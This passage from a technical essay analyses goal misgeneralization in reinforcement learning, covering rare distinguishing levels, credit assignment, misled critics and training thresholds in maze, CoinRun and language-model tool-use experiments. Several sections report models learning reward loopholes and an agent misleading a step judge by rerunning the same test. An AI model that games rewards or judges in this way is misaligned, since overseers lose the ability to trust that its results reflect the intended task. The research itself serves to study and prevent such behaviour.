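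With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $J_1 = 0.01$, a learner trained on labels starts to improve on the rare levels once it gets 96% of the ordinary ones right. An agent trained on rewards gets worse on the rare levels until it gets 99.96% of the ordinary ones right. The exact figures depend on how much of the network the two kinds of level share.

Supervised networks have a related problem called gradient starvation. Examples that an easy feature already classifies confidently contribute very little to learning other features, as in the slowdown that Nagarajan's team described. But the minority images that the easy feature gets wrong still have a high loss, so they continue to push the network towards a better rule. In ray interference, by contrast, the agent learns little from the rare situation because it is failing in it.

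This contrast has limits. Schaul's team notes that supervised networks with several layers but no nonlinear units also learn one thing at a time, with plateaus in between, although low performance does not slow their learning in the same way. Reinforcement learning does not always produce plateaus. Learning one task can also help with another, and a mouse that learns to navigate in ordinary levels will find it easier to reach cheese in distinguishing ones. However, the two-situation problem presents both situations equally often, while a real agent tends to spend more time where it already earns reward, which would make the imbalance worse.

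### Exploration and the starting policy

Some random exploration keeps the learning signal from vanishing completely when the success rate is near zero. Schaul and colleagues found that 10% random actions were enough in the two-situation problem. A detour is much harder to find by chance. If an agent in a maze with four directions takes 10% of its actions at random, it makes any particular wrong turn 2.5% of the time. A detour that requires three such turns in a row would come up about once in 64,000 episodes.

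Exploration can instead target the uncertainty about which features matter. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that agents that explore too little can confuse spurious and causal features, even when they collect their own data. This affected even algorithms with a mathematical guarantee of near-optimal behavior. Such guarantees usually concern reward in the training environment, where relying on a spurious feature may not lower it. They proposed an exploration strategy that lets the agent test hypotheses about causes by interacting with its environment, and this strategy avoided causal confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks. For example, a mouse might go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere and check whether it gets a reward.

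The film-quotation experiments by Clay and colleagues showed that language models depend heavily on their starting policy for exploration. Giving partial credit can reduce this dependence. When the team gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, the model that had gone from 0.48% to 10.0% with the all-or-nothing reward reached nearly 50%.

Partial credit can also cause problems. A model that the team had first fine-tuned on the quotation produced an exact copy less often with partial credit than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses also earned high rewards. On the competition mathematics problem, a model whose correct answer the team had suppressed raised its average reward to about 0.6 but never gave the right answer. A designer who rewards intermediate progress towards the true goal may therefore introduce another proxy goal.

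Clay's team also found that training can strengthen a model's habits even when the rewards carry no useful evidence. They trained models on random rewards that were unrelated to the answers. Answers that a model already gives often also get rewarded often, because they come up more. With only 100 mathematics prompts, OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics by step 400, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from about 65% to 62%. A Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics improved under similar training. Clay's team explains both results by saying that repetition on a narrow set of prompts strengthened whatever each model already tended to do. Training almost entirely on ordinary levels could similarly strengthen an agent's tendency to go to the corner, though the experiment did not test this.

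### Environments that force the encounter

A designer can keep the encounter rate from falling by starting every episode in a distinguishing level at the fork. The encounter rate then equals $\alpha$ however the agent behaves. In Key2Door, starting 5% of training episodes in the last cell without the key would keep contradicting cases in at least 5% of episodes, even for a perfect agent.

In the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse can see the whole maze, and the shortest paths to the cheese and to the corner separate either at its starting cell or on the way to the corner. A mouse heading for the corner must pass this fork, so the encounter rate should stay close to $\alpha$. The agents still needed about 10% distinguishing levels. A falling encounter rate is therefore an unlikely explanation for the high share, and a low success rate at the fork or interference from ordinary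 levels is more plausible. Training language models on single prompts is similar, because the model gets each prompt exactly as often as the designer supplies it. In longer tasks, the model's earlier actions can determine whether it reaches the decision that distinguishes the goals.

The supervised findings can still carry over when an agent produces its own data. If the environment forces the agent to face the choice, $\alpha$ is a fair measure of how often it does, and the remaining difference from supervised learning is how much the agent learns each time.

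Forcing the agent into situations where the two goals separate has drawbacks, however. The designer has to know what those situations are and be able to start the agent in them. Shah's team could have started some episodes without monsters, but only after realizing that a world without monsters was a special case. Their tree-chopping agent's experience wasn't divided into episodes, so they had no starting points to change. An agent that always starts in these situations may also learn to choose correctly there without learning that they are worth a detour, so it could still pass them by in deployment.

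### Testing whether encounters predict the goal

Abdel Sadek's team tracked the share of distinguishing levels that their adversaries selected, which is a share of levels rather than an encounter rate. To find out whether the encounter rate is a better guide than $\alpha$, researchers would also need to log, for each episode, whether the agent reached the fork, what it did there and how many steps the episode took. They would then test which quantity best predicts the agent's return on new distinguishing levels.

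The environment needs a detour of adjustable length so that $\alpha$ and the encounter rate can vary separately. One group of agents could train with $\alpha = 10\%$ and a 2% chance of reaching the fork in a distinguishing level, and a second with $\alpha = 1\%$ and a 20% chance. Both would have an encounter rate of 0.2%. A third group, with $\alpha = 10\%$ and a 20% chance, would have a rate of 2%. If the encounter rate determines the learned goal, the first two groups should end up alike and the third should do better. If $\alpha$ determines it, the first group should resemble the third.

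A correlation between encounters and goals would not show that encounters shape the goal, because an agent that already pursues the cheese will visit the fork more often. Researchers could reduce this problem by predicting the final goal from encounters early in training. A stronger test would pair each agent with a copy that starts from the same parameters. The training program would start the copy's next episode at a fork whenever the original reached one, and keep the copy away from forks otherwise. If the copies usually ended up with the same goal as their originals, even when $\alpha$ differed between pairs, that would be good evidence that encounters matter more than the designer's share.

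## Assigning credit to the decision that separates the goals

An agent that reaches the fork and sometimes chooses well may still not learn that the choice mattered. In a maze or a CoinRun level, the agent takes dozens or hundreds of other actions before and after that choice, and it receives the reward only at the end. Working out which actions caused the reward is called credit assignment.

### One decision among many

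The simplest policy gradient methods weight every action in an episode by the same return. After a success, the update makes all the agent's actions more likely, including its mistakes. The effects of irrelevant actions cancel out only over many episodes. GRPO likewise gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software engineering set-up in which language model agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call on turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

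A sample-size calculation shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose that taking the cheese branch raises the mouse's chance of success in a distinguishing level by $\Delta = 0.1$, from 0.45 to 0.55. The effect is small because the mouse may get lost after a good choice or turn back after a bad one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the variance $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25. If the mouse takes the cheese branch in a share $q$ of $n$ such episodes, the difference in average reward between the branches has a standard error of

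$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{nq} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-q)}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}}.$$

If both branches are equally common, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The effect of 0.1 equals two standard errors when $0.1 = 2/\sqrt{n}$, which gives $n = 400$. At $\alpha = 2\%$, the agent needs 20,000 episodes to collect 400 disambiguating ones. It needs more if the mouse rarely takes the cheese branch.

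| Share of visits on which the mouse takes the cheese branch | Disambiguating episodes needed | Episodes in all at α = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 20,000 |
| 10% | about 1,100 | about 56,000 |
| 1% | about 10,100 | about 505,000 |

In this example, the choice at the fork accounts for only 1% of the variance in reward. The vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues studied are not the obstacle, because the reward's standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for rewards of 0 and 1.

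A single label on the deciding action, by contrast, identifies the right branch whatever the mouse does afterwards. At $\alpha = 2\%$, one in 50 examples has such a label. This comparison overstates the difference in total training time, because a classifier also needs many varied examples to learn to recognize cheese in new mazes.

Training updates the policy before the signal is statistically significant, and each update points in the right direction on average. After roughly 400 episodes, the accumulated signal starts to stand out from the noise, but an effect of this size would still pass the two-standard-error mark only about half the time. Passing it 80% of the time takes about 800 episodes.

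No single batch comes close to these numbers. Langosco and colleagues use batches of 16,384 steps, each divided into eight parts of 2,048. At 50 to 500 steps per CoinRun episode, a batch holds about 33 to 330 episodes, of which fewer than seven would be in distinguishing levels at $\alpha = 2\%$. Collecting 20,000 episodes would take roughly 60 to 600 batches, and the policy changes after each one.

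### How discounting and value estimates help

Discounting reduces the noise from events long after an action, but it also reduces the credit an action gets for delayed rewards. Langosco's team used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away keeps 90% of its value and one 500 steps away keeps 61%. With a factor of 0.99, those rewards would keep 37% and less than 1% of their value, respectively.

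A critic can give feedback sooner. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the new estimate. The difference is a kind of surprise:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If a critic knows that the cheese branch is worth 0.55 and the corner branch 0.45, a fork where both are equally likely is worth 0.50. Ignoring discounting, taking the cheese branch brings an immediate surprise of $+0.05$ and taking the corner branch one of $-0.05$. Neither depends on what happens later. PPO usually combines these surprises by generalized advantage estimation:

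$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much weight later surprises get in an action's credit. At $\lambda = 1$ they all count in full, apart from discounting, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the first one counts. Langosco's team used 0.95, so a surprise 20 steps after an action counts for 35% of its size, and one 100 steps after it counts for about 0.5%. An early decision in a long level therefore gets its credit almost entirely through the critic.

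But the critic has to learn the difference between 0.55 and 0.45 from the same noisy rewards. Unlike a single policy update, it can combine evidence from many batches, but it still needs that evidence. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compares ordinary critics with a much more accurate value function, fitted to 5 million state-action pairs. The paper reports far less noisy gradients with the more accurate function, although even the ordinary critic improved agents significantly.

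More recent experiments have tested whether critics can rank individual actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, stopped language model agents partway through household and shopping tasks, sampled several possible next actions, and played each one out several times. They checked whether a PPO critic ranked the actions in the same order as the results. Its ranking accuracy fell almost to chance for decisions furthest from the end of the task, although it could still predict returns to some extent. *VinePPO* (2024) reports a similar weakness in mathematical reasoning, where critics barely beat chance at ranking candidate steps.

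Better algorithms recover some of this loss. Liu's team added a second output to the critic that predicts whether the task will eventually succeed, and credited each action with the change in that prediction. In the household tasks, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to 97.4%, from 80.4% under ordinary PPO. Neither experiment involved a proxy goal, but a fork early in a long maze is the kind of distant decision that these critics ranked badly.

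Comparing attempts that pass through the same state removes the need for a critic, but it can give lucky actions too much credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that eight attempts reached. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and also succeeded. Normalizing the results within this group gives B an advantage of 0.38 and A an average advantage of −0.05, even though one success is very little evidence about B. The share of states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training because the policy increasingly favored one action.

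Li's team pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average for its state, which improved success rates on both of their benchmarks. However, this correction could hurt goal learning. If seven mice go to the corner and one finds the cheese, the correction also weakens the credit for that one trip, which may be the agent's best evidence.

### A misled critic in CoinRun

The critic can learn its own wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues examined 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and found that the critic assigned high value to positions near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the team could not rule out that the coin had some effect.

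When the team made the wall permeable, an agent that followed this critic would have stayed there, but the actor ran through it every time. The actor and critic learned different proxies even though they shared image-processing layers.

A critic with the wrong goal can reverse the learning signal. Suppose the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level when the critic's estimate is 6. The estimate rises steadily to 9 over the next 100 steps, and the episode then ends at the wall without a reward. Ignoring discounting, each step towards the wall brings a surprise of $+0.03$, and the end brings one of $-9$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of running past the coin is about

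$$0.03 \times 19.9 - 9 \times 0.006 \approx +0.54.$$

The update therefore makes the agent more likely to run past the coin, although it lost the whole reward by doing so. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage would be $3 - 9 = -6$, which has the right sign but includes all the noise from the rest of the episode.

These numbers are illustrative, and repeatedly reaching the wall without a reward should eventually correct the critic. How soon this happens depends on whether the critic learns to distinguish levels where the coin is elsewhere. Critics are usually trained to minimize their average squared error in predicting returns, which makes them supervised learners, so Claim 1 should apply to them. If only 2% of levels have a random coin, a critic can predict most returns well while ignoring the coin. A small $\alpha$ might then harm the agent in two ways, by providing too few informative rewards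 and by producing a critic that evaluates them incorrectly.

Ordinary classification has no counterpart to this, because the label determines the update without a second learned network in between. Langosco's tests do not show how large the effect is when $\alpha$ is above zero, because the agent never trained on a level that distinguishes the goals.

The shared layers may not have contained much information about the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the internal state of a CoinRun agent trained with PPO did not seem to represent the coin at all. The pretrained Waterbirds networks, by contrast, recognized birds well even without minority images in training, so retraining the last layer was enough. If an agent's features don't represent the coin, retraining only its last layer would not help.

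### Keys before chests

A proxy goal can also receive credit because it comes earlier and more often than the true goal. One example is Langosco's Keys and Chests maze, where only chests earned reward but keys were scarce in training.

If an agent picks up a given key half the time and always finds a chest for a key it holds, that key is worth 0.5 in expected reward before the agent reaches it. Picking it up raises this to 1, an advantage of $+0.5$. Opening the chest brings a reward of 1 but uses up a key worth 1, so its advantage is about zero. Most of the credit therefore goes to collecting keys, even though collecting them earns no reward directly.

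This credit is correct in training but misleading in the test levels, where half the keys were worthless and the agents collected them anyway. Occasionally the agents spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in their own inventory, which was shown in the top right corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that this more frequent feedback may explain the proxy, but they did not test the explanation separately. Keys might also be easier to recognize, or an agent might learn to collect everything. To isolate timing, researchers could keep the objects and final rewards the same and vary only the delay between finding a key and opening a chest.

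Early credit can also affect what an agent learns later. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents that had trained on one goal kept valuing its features after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as color, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. An agent that has already learned to value a corner may therefore give the corner some of the credit that belongs to the cheese. The experiments support this inference only indirectly, because they changed the goal between training stages and did not mix in rare levels that distinguish the goals.

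### A cue that leads to the wrong tool

The closest experiment on language models tests a spurious feature that affects an intermediate decision. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set combined 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, with 500 mathematics questions from DeepMath, which usually benefit from Python. They trained the model for 30 steps with GRPO, using eight attempts per question, and rewarded only correct final answers.

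In each training run, the team attached one irrelevant cue to every question in one of the two sets. Three cues suggested searching: a tag resembling a web index entry, a "reference" tag, and an instruction about answer format. Three others, including a Python notebook header, suggested code. To test whether a model had come to rely on the cue, the team asked it the same questions with and without the cue and compared how often it used the associated tool.

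The table shows the increase in unneeded searches on mathematics questions, in percentage points. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the models had not trained on.

| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Increase on DeepMath | Increase on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-format instruction | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| Web-index tag | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Reference tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |

The web-index cue raised the share of GSM8K questions with searches from 0.9% to 40.1%, while models trained without cues showed increases of at most 1.8 points. Accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it. The model could search and still answer correctly without using the results, so the final reward did little to discourage searching. Accuracy fell more with the answer-format cue, from 93.4% to 81.6%, so unneeded searches may not always be harmless.

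Cues that suggested using code had no comparable effect. When the team attached them to the mathematics questions, the model used Python on factual questions little or no more than in the controls. The imbalance was identical, because the two question sets were the same size and each cue appeared on every question in its set. But the model learned more on the factual questions, where its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% during training, than on DeepMath, where it stayed between 45% and 50%.

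Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only if the model has learned to use the tool well. Credit assignment may explain why. If searching makes a correct answer more likely, the reward strengthens searching when the cue is present. If Python makes little difference to success, the reward should not consistently strengthen either Python use or its association with a cue.

The cues also differed, so the team swapped them. Search cues attached to mathematics questions still produced almost no extra use of Python. Code cues attached to factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. A large effect therefore required a cue that suggested the right tool, as well as competence with that tool.

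The role of competence remains an inference because the team observed competence without manipulating it, and the factual and mathematical tasks differ in many other ways. A stronger test would train some copies of the model to use Python well, then attach the same code cues for all copies. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The team varied the strength of the correlation for one cue, the answer-format instruction. When all the training questions with this cue were factual, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points when 10% of the questions with the cue contradicted the association, and 11.7 points at 20%. At 30% it was zero, and at 40% and 50% it was no more than 2.1 points. A contradicting share of 10% or 20% therefore weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it. Because each share was tested in only one run, we can't tell precisely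 at what share the shortcut disappears.

Yang's team also removed the effect by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points, half the reward for a correct answer. The cues then raised unneeded searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics did not fall. This worked even though no mathematics question in training carried a search cue, so the model had not seen the usual kind of counterexample.

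The penalty changed how much a needless search affects the reward. In the earlier sample-size calculation, raising the difference from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the number of episodes from 400 to 16. The reported results with this penalty cover only mathematics questions, so they do not show whether it also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

### Labels on single decisions

If a designer can judge the deciding action directly, the problem looks much more like classification. A label or an immediate reward for that action removes the noise that the rest of the episode would add, however long the episode is. The disagreement is about how much this helps and whether anyone can supply the labels.

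In theory, a reward at the end of an episode can be enough if the data cover the important choices. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total rewards in a fixed dataset is no harder than learning from a reward for every step, up to polynomial factors in the episode length $H$. Ren and Xie (2026) found in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the unavoidable increase in difficulty is one extra factor of $H$.

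Both guarantees depend on coverage, measured by the ratio of how often the best policy takes an action to how often that action appears in the data. If the best mouse always takes the cheese branch and the mice in the data do so on 1% of their visits, the ratio is 100. The number of episodes needed in Ren and Xie's bound grows in proportion to this ratio. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an agent that already almost always goes to the corner.

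The kind of reward also matters. Ren and Xie proved that if an episode of $H$ steps counts as a success only when every step succeeds, learning may require on the order of $2^H$ episodes, or about a million for 20 steps. For agents that collect their own data, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) reports that dividing an episode into more segments, each with its own feedback, speeds up learning considerably if the feedback is binary but helps little if the agent already sees the sum of its rewards.

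On-policy distillation provides frequent feedback because a stronger teacher model supplies a target at every token of the student's own attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it for tasks where the student almost never succeeds, since the student can learn from the teacher without first finding a solution. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that targets on only 0.1% to 1% of tokens, selected for how useful and reliable their signal was, sometimes matched or beat targets on all tokens in mathematical and medical reasoning.

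Those results suggest that labeling a few deciding actions could be enough, but the teacher must pursue the true goal. A teacher that also goes to the corner would frequently and precisely train the student to pursue the proxy. A teacher also can't correct the student's choice at the fork if the student never gets there, so the encounter rate still matters.

A simulator can supply evidence without a teacher. The designer saves the state at a fork, runs each branch many times and compares the results, much as *VinePPO* estimates the value of intermediate steps. In the earlier example, 200 continuations from each branch would replace 20,000 full episodes. Zhang warns that this comparison measures the effect of an action only if both branches start from the same state, including anything the agent cannot see. For example, repeating the text of a conversation does not restore a website or database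 that has changed.

Human labels for individual steps are expensive, and automatic judges can introduce new proxy goals. Two textbooks disagree about the second risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewards for individual steps as harder to exploit than rewards for final answers, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may learn to produce steps that merely sound right. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) supports the warning with an example in which an agent that should repeatedly fix and retest a program can mislead the judge by running the same test several times. The paper's remedy is an additional check that can only subtract reward, so the agent cannot earn reward by gaming it.

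The designer must also know which decisions to label. This is easy in the maze, where the two goals require different turns, but in a long task with an unknown proxy goal, the action that separates the goals may look like any other. Labeling every action to be safe makes labeling expensive again.

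## Whether a threshold exists and holds across environments

A designer who can't label the deciding action can still add levels in which that action decides the reward. Only experiments can show how many such levels are enough. But the supervised finding that a learner can do almost perfectly on average while failing in every rare case applies unchanged to agents.

### What carries over exactly

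Training seldom finds the best possible policy. To allow for this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends at some policy whose expected return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy $\pi$ within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, while on the true goal

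$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment, and $C$ is the loss that makes a level count as distinguishing.

The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal, and does so at the expense of the true goal in every distinguishing level. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every level, with $\alpha = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 2\%$, $\beta = 100\%$ and $C = 0.5$. Then

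$$\text{return in training} \ge 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99 \ge 1 - 0.02,$$

$$\text{return in deployment} < 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The first line holds because an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in a distinguishing level. The second holds because every deployment level is distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each.

The bound in claim 1 allows a classifier an error rate of up to $\varepsilon/m$ on a minority fraction $m$, and it is based on the same average. Replacing $m$ with $\alpha$ and errors with lost return gives the argument for agents. Training on rewards instead of labels makes no difference here, because neither argument depends on how the learner learns.

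For the same reason, the theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that always fetches the cheese earns 1.0 in the example, so it is also within the tolerance. Training could find either policy, depending on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek's team deliberately left out of the theorem.

An $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ is no guarantee of safety either. If pursuing the proxy goal loses an average of $s$ in distinguishing levels, it lowers the training return by $\alpha s$ and stays within the tolerance as long as

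$$\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon}{s}.$$

The theorem covers every possible loss by assuming the largest, $s = 1$, but many proxy goals lose much less. In the Keys and Chests maze, with the team's discount factor of 0.999, an agent that opens every chest 60 steps late because it was collecting useless keys still gets $0.999^{60} \approx 94\%$ of the best return. With a tolerance of 2%, that agent's loss stays within the limit until about a third of the levels are distinguishing, while the loss of a mouse that never reaches the cheese stays within it only up to about 2%.

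Even with the same optimizer, the threshold should vary with how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal. It also depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows before training.

### Sweeps in three grid worlds

To find where agents change goals, Abdel Sadek's team trained them with domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds, and also ran 0% and 100% for comparison. Each level was a 13-by-13 grid with walls in about a quarter of its cells. Each policy update used 128 steps from each of 256 new levels. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests, where ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. The team trained agents with eight random seeds in the corner maze, and tested each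 agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

The table lists their results alongside those from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between 0% and 2%. The counts are calculated from the training lengths.

| Environment | Levels in training | Share that was enough | Contradicting levels at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1.6 million | about 10% | about 156,000 |
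| Cheese on a dish | 1.6 million | about 1% | about 16,000 |
| Keys and Chests | 3.1 million | about 10% | about 310,000 |
| CoinRun | 100,000, replayed | 2%, for a large improvement | 2,000, each played 4 to 40 times |

The wrong goal therefore persisted at shares of distinguishing levels that would seem ample for a classifier. In the corner maze, agents still misgeneralized when 1% of levels, or more than 15,000, had the cheese outside the corner. Unsolvable levels don't explain this. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of these levels, but in about 18% of those with the cheese in the corner, because a corner is easier to block. Excluding unsolvable levels would therefore raise a nominal 10% share of distinguishing levels to about 11%.

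CoinRun gives weaker evidence for a threshold than the table may suggest. Abdel Sadek's team describes a 2% share as preventing goal misgeneralization there, but failures continued to fall at larger shares. The share needed therefore depends on how many failures a designer will accept.

The threshold can also vary within a single environment. In the dish maze, the agent observes a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the cheese, and in the main experiments six identical grids marked the dish, to bias the network towards the proxy goal. With only one dish grid, agents were somewhat robust even at small values of $\alpha$. Adding more copies of the dish grid made agents trained on a fixed mix much more likely to pursue the dish.

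The mazes and rewards did not change, so the difference must come from how prominently the network sees the dish. This is good evidence for a counterpart to claim 5, that an easier spurious feature requires a larger minority fraction. It also weakens the case for treating the table's 1% as a rule for the dish maze, because that figure depends on an arbitrary choice of six grids. With one grid each for cheese and dish, neither object is more prominent, and a few contradicting levels may be enough to determine which one the agent learns to pursue.

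### Levels that contradict the proxy only slightly

The share of levels that contradict the proxy goal doesn't measure how strongly each level contradicts it. Langosco's maze agents trained with the cheese placed at random in a region around the upper right corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. They relied on location until the region was quite large.

Almost all of those training levels contradicted the goal of going to the corner. If a region of size 4 means a square of 16 open cells, the cheese is away from the corner in 15 levels out of 16. But the penalty for following this proxy goal is tiny. A mouse that heads for the corner of such a region ends up a few steps from the cheese, and at a discount factor of 0.999 a detour of five steps reduces the return by 0.5%.

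They also don't rule out a similar proxy. A mouse that goes to the upper right part of the maze and then looks for cheese does well in every training level. For that goal $\alpha$ is close to zero, even though it is about 94% for the goal of going to the exact corner. Each value of $\alpha$ applies to one proxy goal, and the designer may have the wrong one in mind.

In their corner maze, Abdel Sadek's team mixed ordinary levels with levels that had the cheese in a small square around the corner, and varied the size of the square. Agents trained on a fixed mix got low returns when tested on mazes with the cheese anywhere, whatever the size of the square. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah's agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level. Environments seem to differ as much in how far the contradicting levels must depart from the usual ones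 as in how many of them an agent needs.

### A share or a count

If every run has the same length, doubling the share of contradicting levels also doubles their number, so researchers can't tell which of the two matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the run length in the dish maze, training with three seeds for up to 1,500 million steps. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, agents that still misgeneralized after 200 million steps gradually stopped doing so with more training. At smaller shares, extra training brought diminishing returns, and 1,500 million steps reduced misgeneralization less than most of the team's regret-based methods did in 200 million.

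A fixed minimum share can't explain why results at 0.1% improved with longer training, because the share stayed the same. A minimum number of contradicting levels, somewhere between 1,560 and 11,700, would explain both that improvement and the failures at the smallest shares. At 1%, 200 million steps contain about 15,600 contradicting levels, which was enough. At 0.1%, the same number of steps contains about 1,560, which was too few, but the longer run succeeded with about 11,700 over 1,500 million steps. At 0.01%, even the longest run contains only about 1,170.

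Abdel Sadek's team instead suggests that longer training lowers the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and therefore the share an agent needs. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it used only three seeds. Under either explanation, a designer could partly make up for a small share by training for longer.

A minimum count does not hold across environments any better than a minimum share. About 15,600 contradicting levels were enough in the dish maze but not in the corner maze, although both used the same training algorithm and number of steps. The agents may have needed a certain number of successes in those levels, in which case the success rate $p$ matters too.

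Evidence for a count of successes comes from language models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of 14 undesirable behaviors a model would learn from a reward that sometimes accepted them. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each behavior and how often the reward accepted it. The product of these two rates, times the 256 answers in each update, is the expected number of rewarded samples per update:

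$$\text{rewarded samples per update} = 256 \times \text{production rate} \times \text{reward rate}.$$

A behavior counted as having taken hold once its rewarded share of test answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first behavior to take hold was the one with the highest product of reward rate and production rate. Reward rate alone correctly predicted the first behavior in 6 of the 12 runs, and production rate alone in 2. Each behavior had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded samples before it took hold, and doubling the product roughly halved the number of updates needed.

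That study concerns flawed rewards, which accept answers they should reject. Goal misgeneralization occurs even when every reward is correct, so applying the result here is an inference. The arithmetic is still easy to transfer. If each update uses 256 episodes and the agent always reaches the fork, it collects $256 \times \alpha \times p$ rewards per update for choosing the true goal over the proxy. The last column of the table shows how many updates the agent would need, at its initial success rate, to collect between 234 and 804 of these rewards.

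| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Success rate (p) | Successes per update | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.026 | 9,100 to 31,400 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.26 | 910 to 3,140 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.26 | 910 to 3,140 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.6 | 91 to 314 |

A run of 200 million steps in the cheese mazes has about 6,100 updates. If the success rate $p$ were 1%, a 1% share would be too small and a 10% share large enough, as in the corner maze. If $p$ were 10%, a 1% share would be enough, as in the dish maze. This match is very weak evidence, because nobody measured $p$ in either maze and other values would not fit. But it shows how a single rule about successes could produce thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

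The figures in the last column are probably too high, because $p$ rises as the agent learns. Lyu's team also saw this rise in their main runs, where the first behaviors to take hold collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. Rewards also differ in their effect. The team trained with GRPO, which gives more weight to a rare success, and no behavior took hold on easy prompts, where most attempts succeeded. All of the evidence comes from one small model, which the team fine-tuned to raise the production rates and then trained for 300 updates on mathematics questions.

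Competition between behaviors is another difference. With $\alpha = 2\%$, a mouse that goes to the corner in 99% of its episodes collects about 248 rewards per update for doing so, so under a rule about which behavior takes hold first, the corner would always win. What happens afterwards is more relevant. In four of Lyu's runs, a common behavior with a lower reward rate competed with a rarer one with a higher rate, and the common one always took hold first. The rarer one later replaced it in three runs, but in the fourth the model had stopped producing the rarer behavior, and the common one stayed.

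Fetching the cheese could overtake going to the corner in the same way, since it earns a reward in every solvable level and going to the corner does so in only 98% of them. But the mouse would have to keep trying to fetch the cheese until then, and the change would probably take much longer than in those four runs, because the reward rates differ by only 2 percentage points instead of 17 to 29.

### Order and chance

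Two runs with the same share, count and success rate can still produce agents with different goals, partly because of timing. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, values learned early persisted and held back later ones. Of the 108 agents, 96 trained on one goal object for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably when the two objects shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they shared none.

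Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the sum reaches a target $T$. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and their values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond $T/2$ each. When the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies half the target, so red and cross gain only $T/4$ each. The cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained only on red crosses.

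Applied to cheese and corners, the same arithmetic gives a striking result:

- **Cheese in the corner first:** cheese and corner both reach $T/2$. A second stage with the cheese elsewhere raises cheese to $T$ but leaves the corner at $T/2$.
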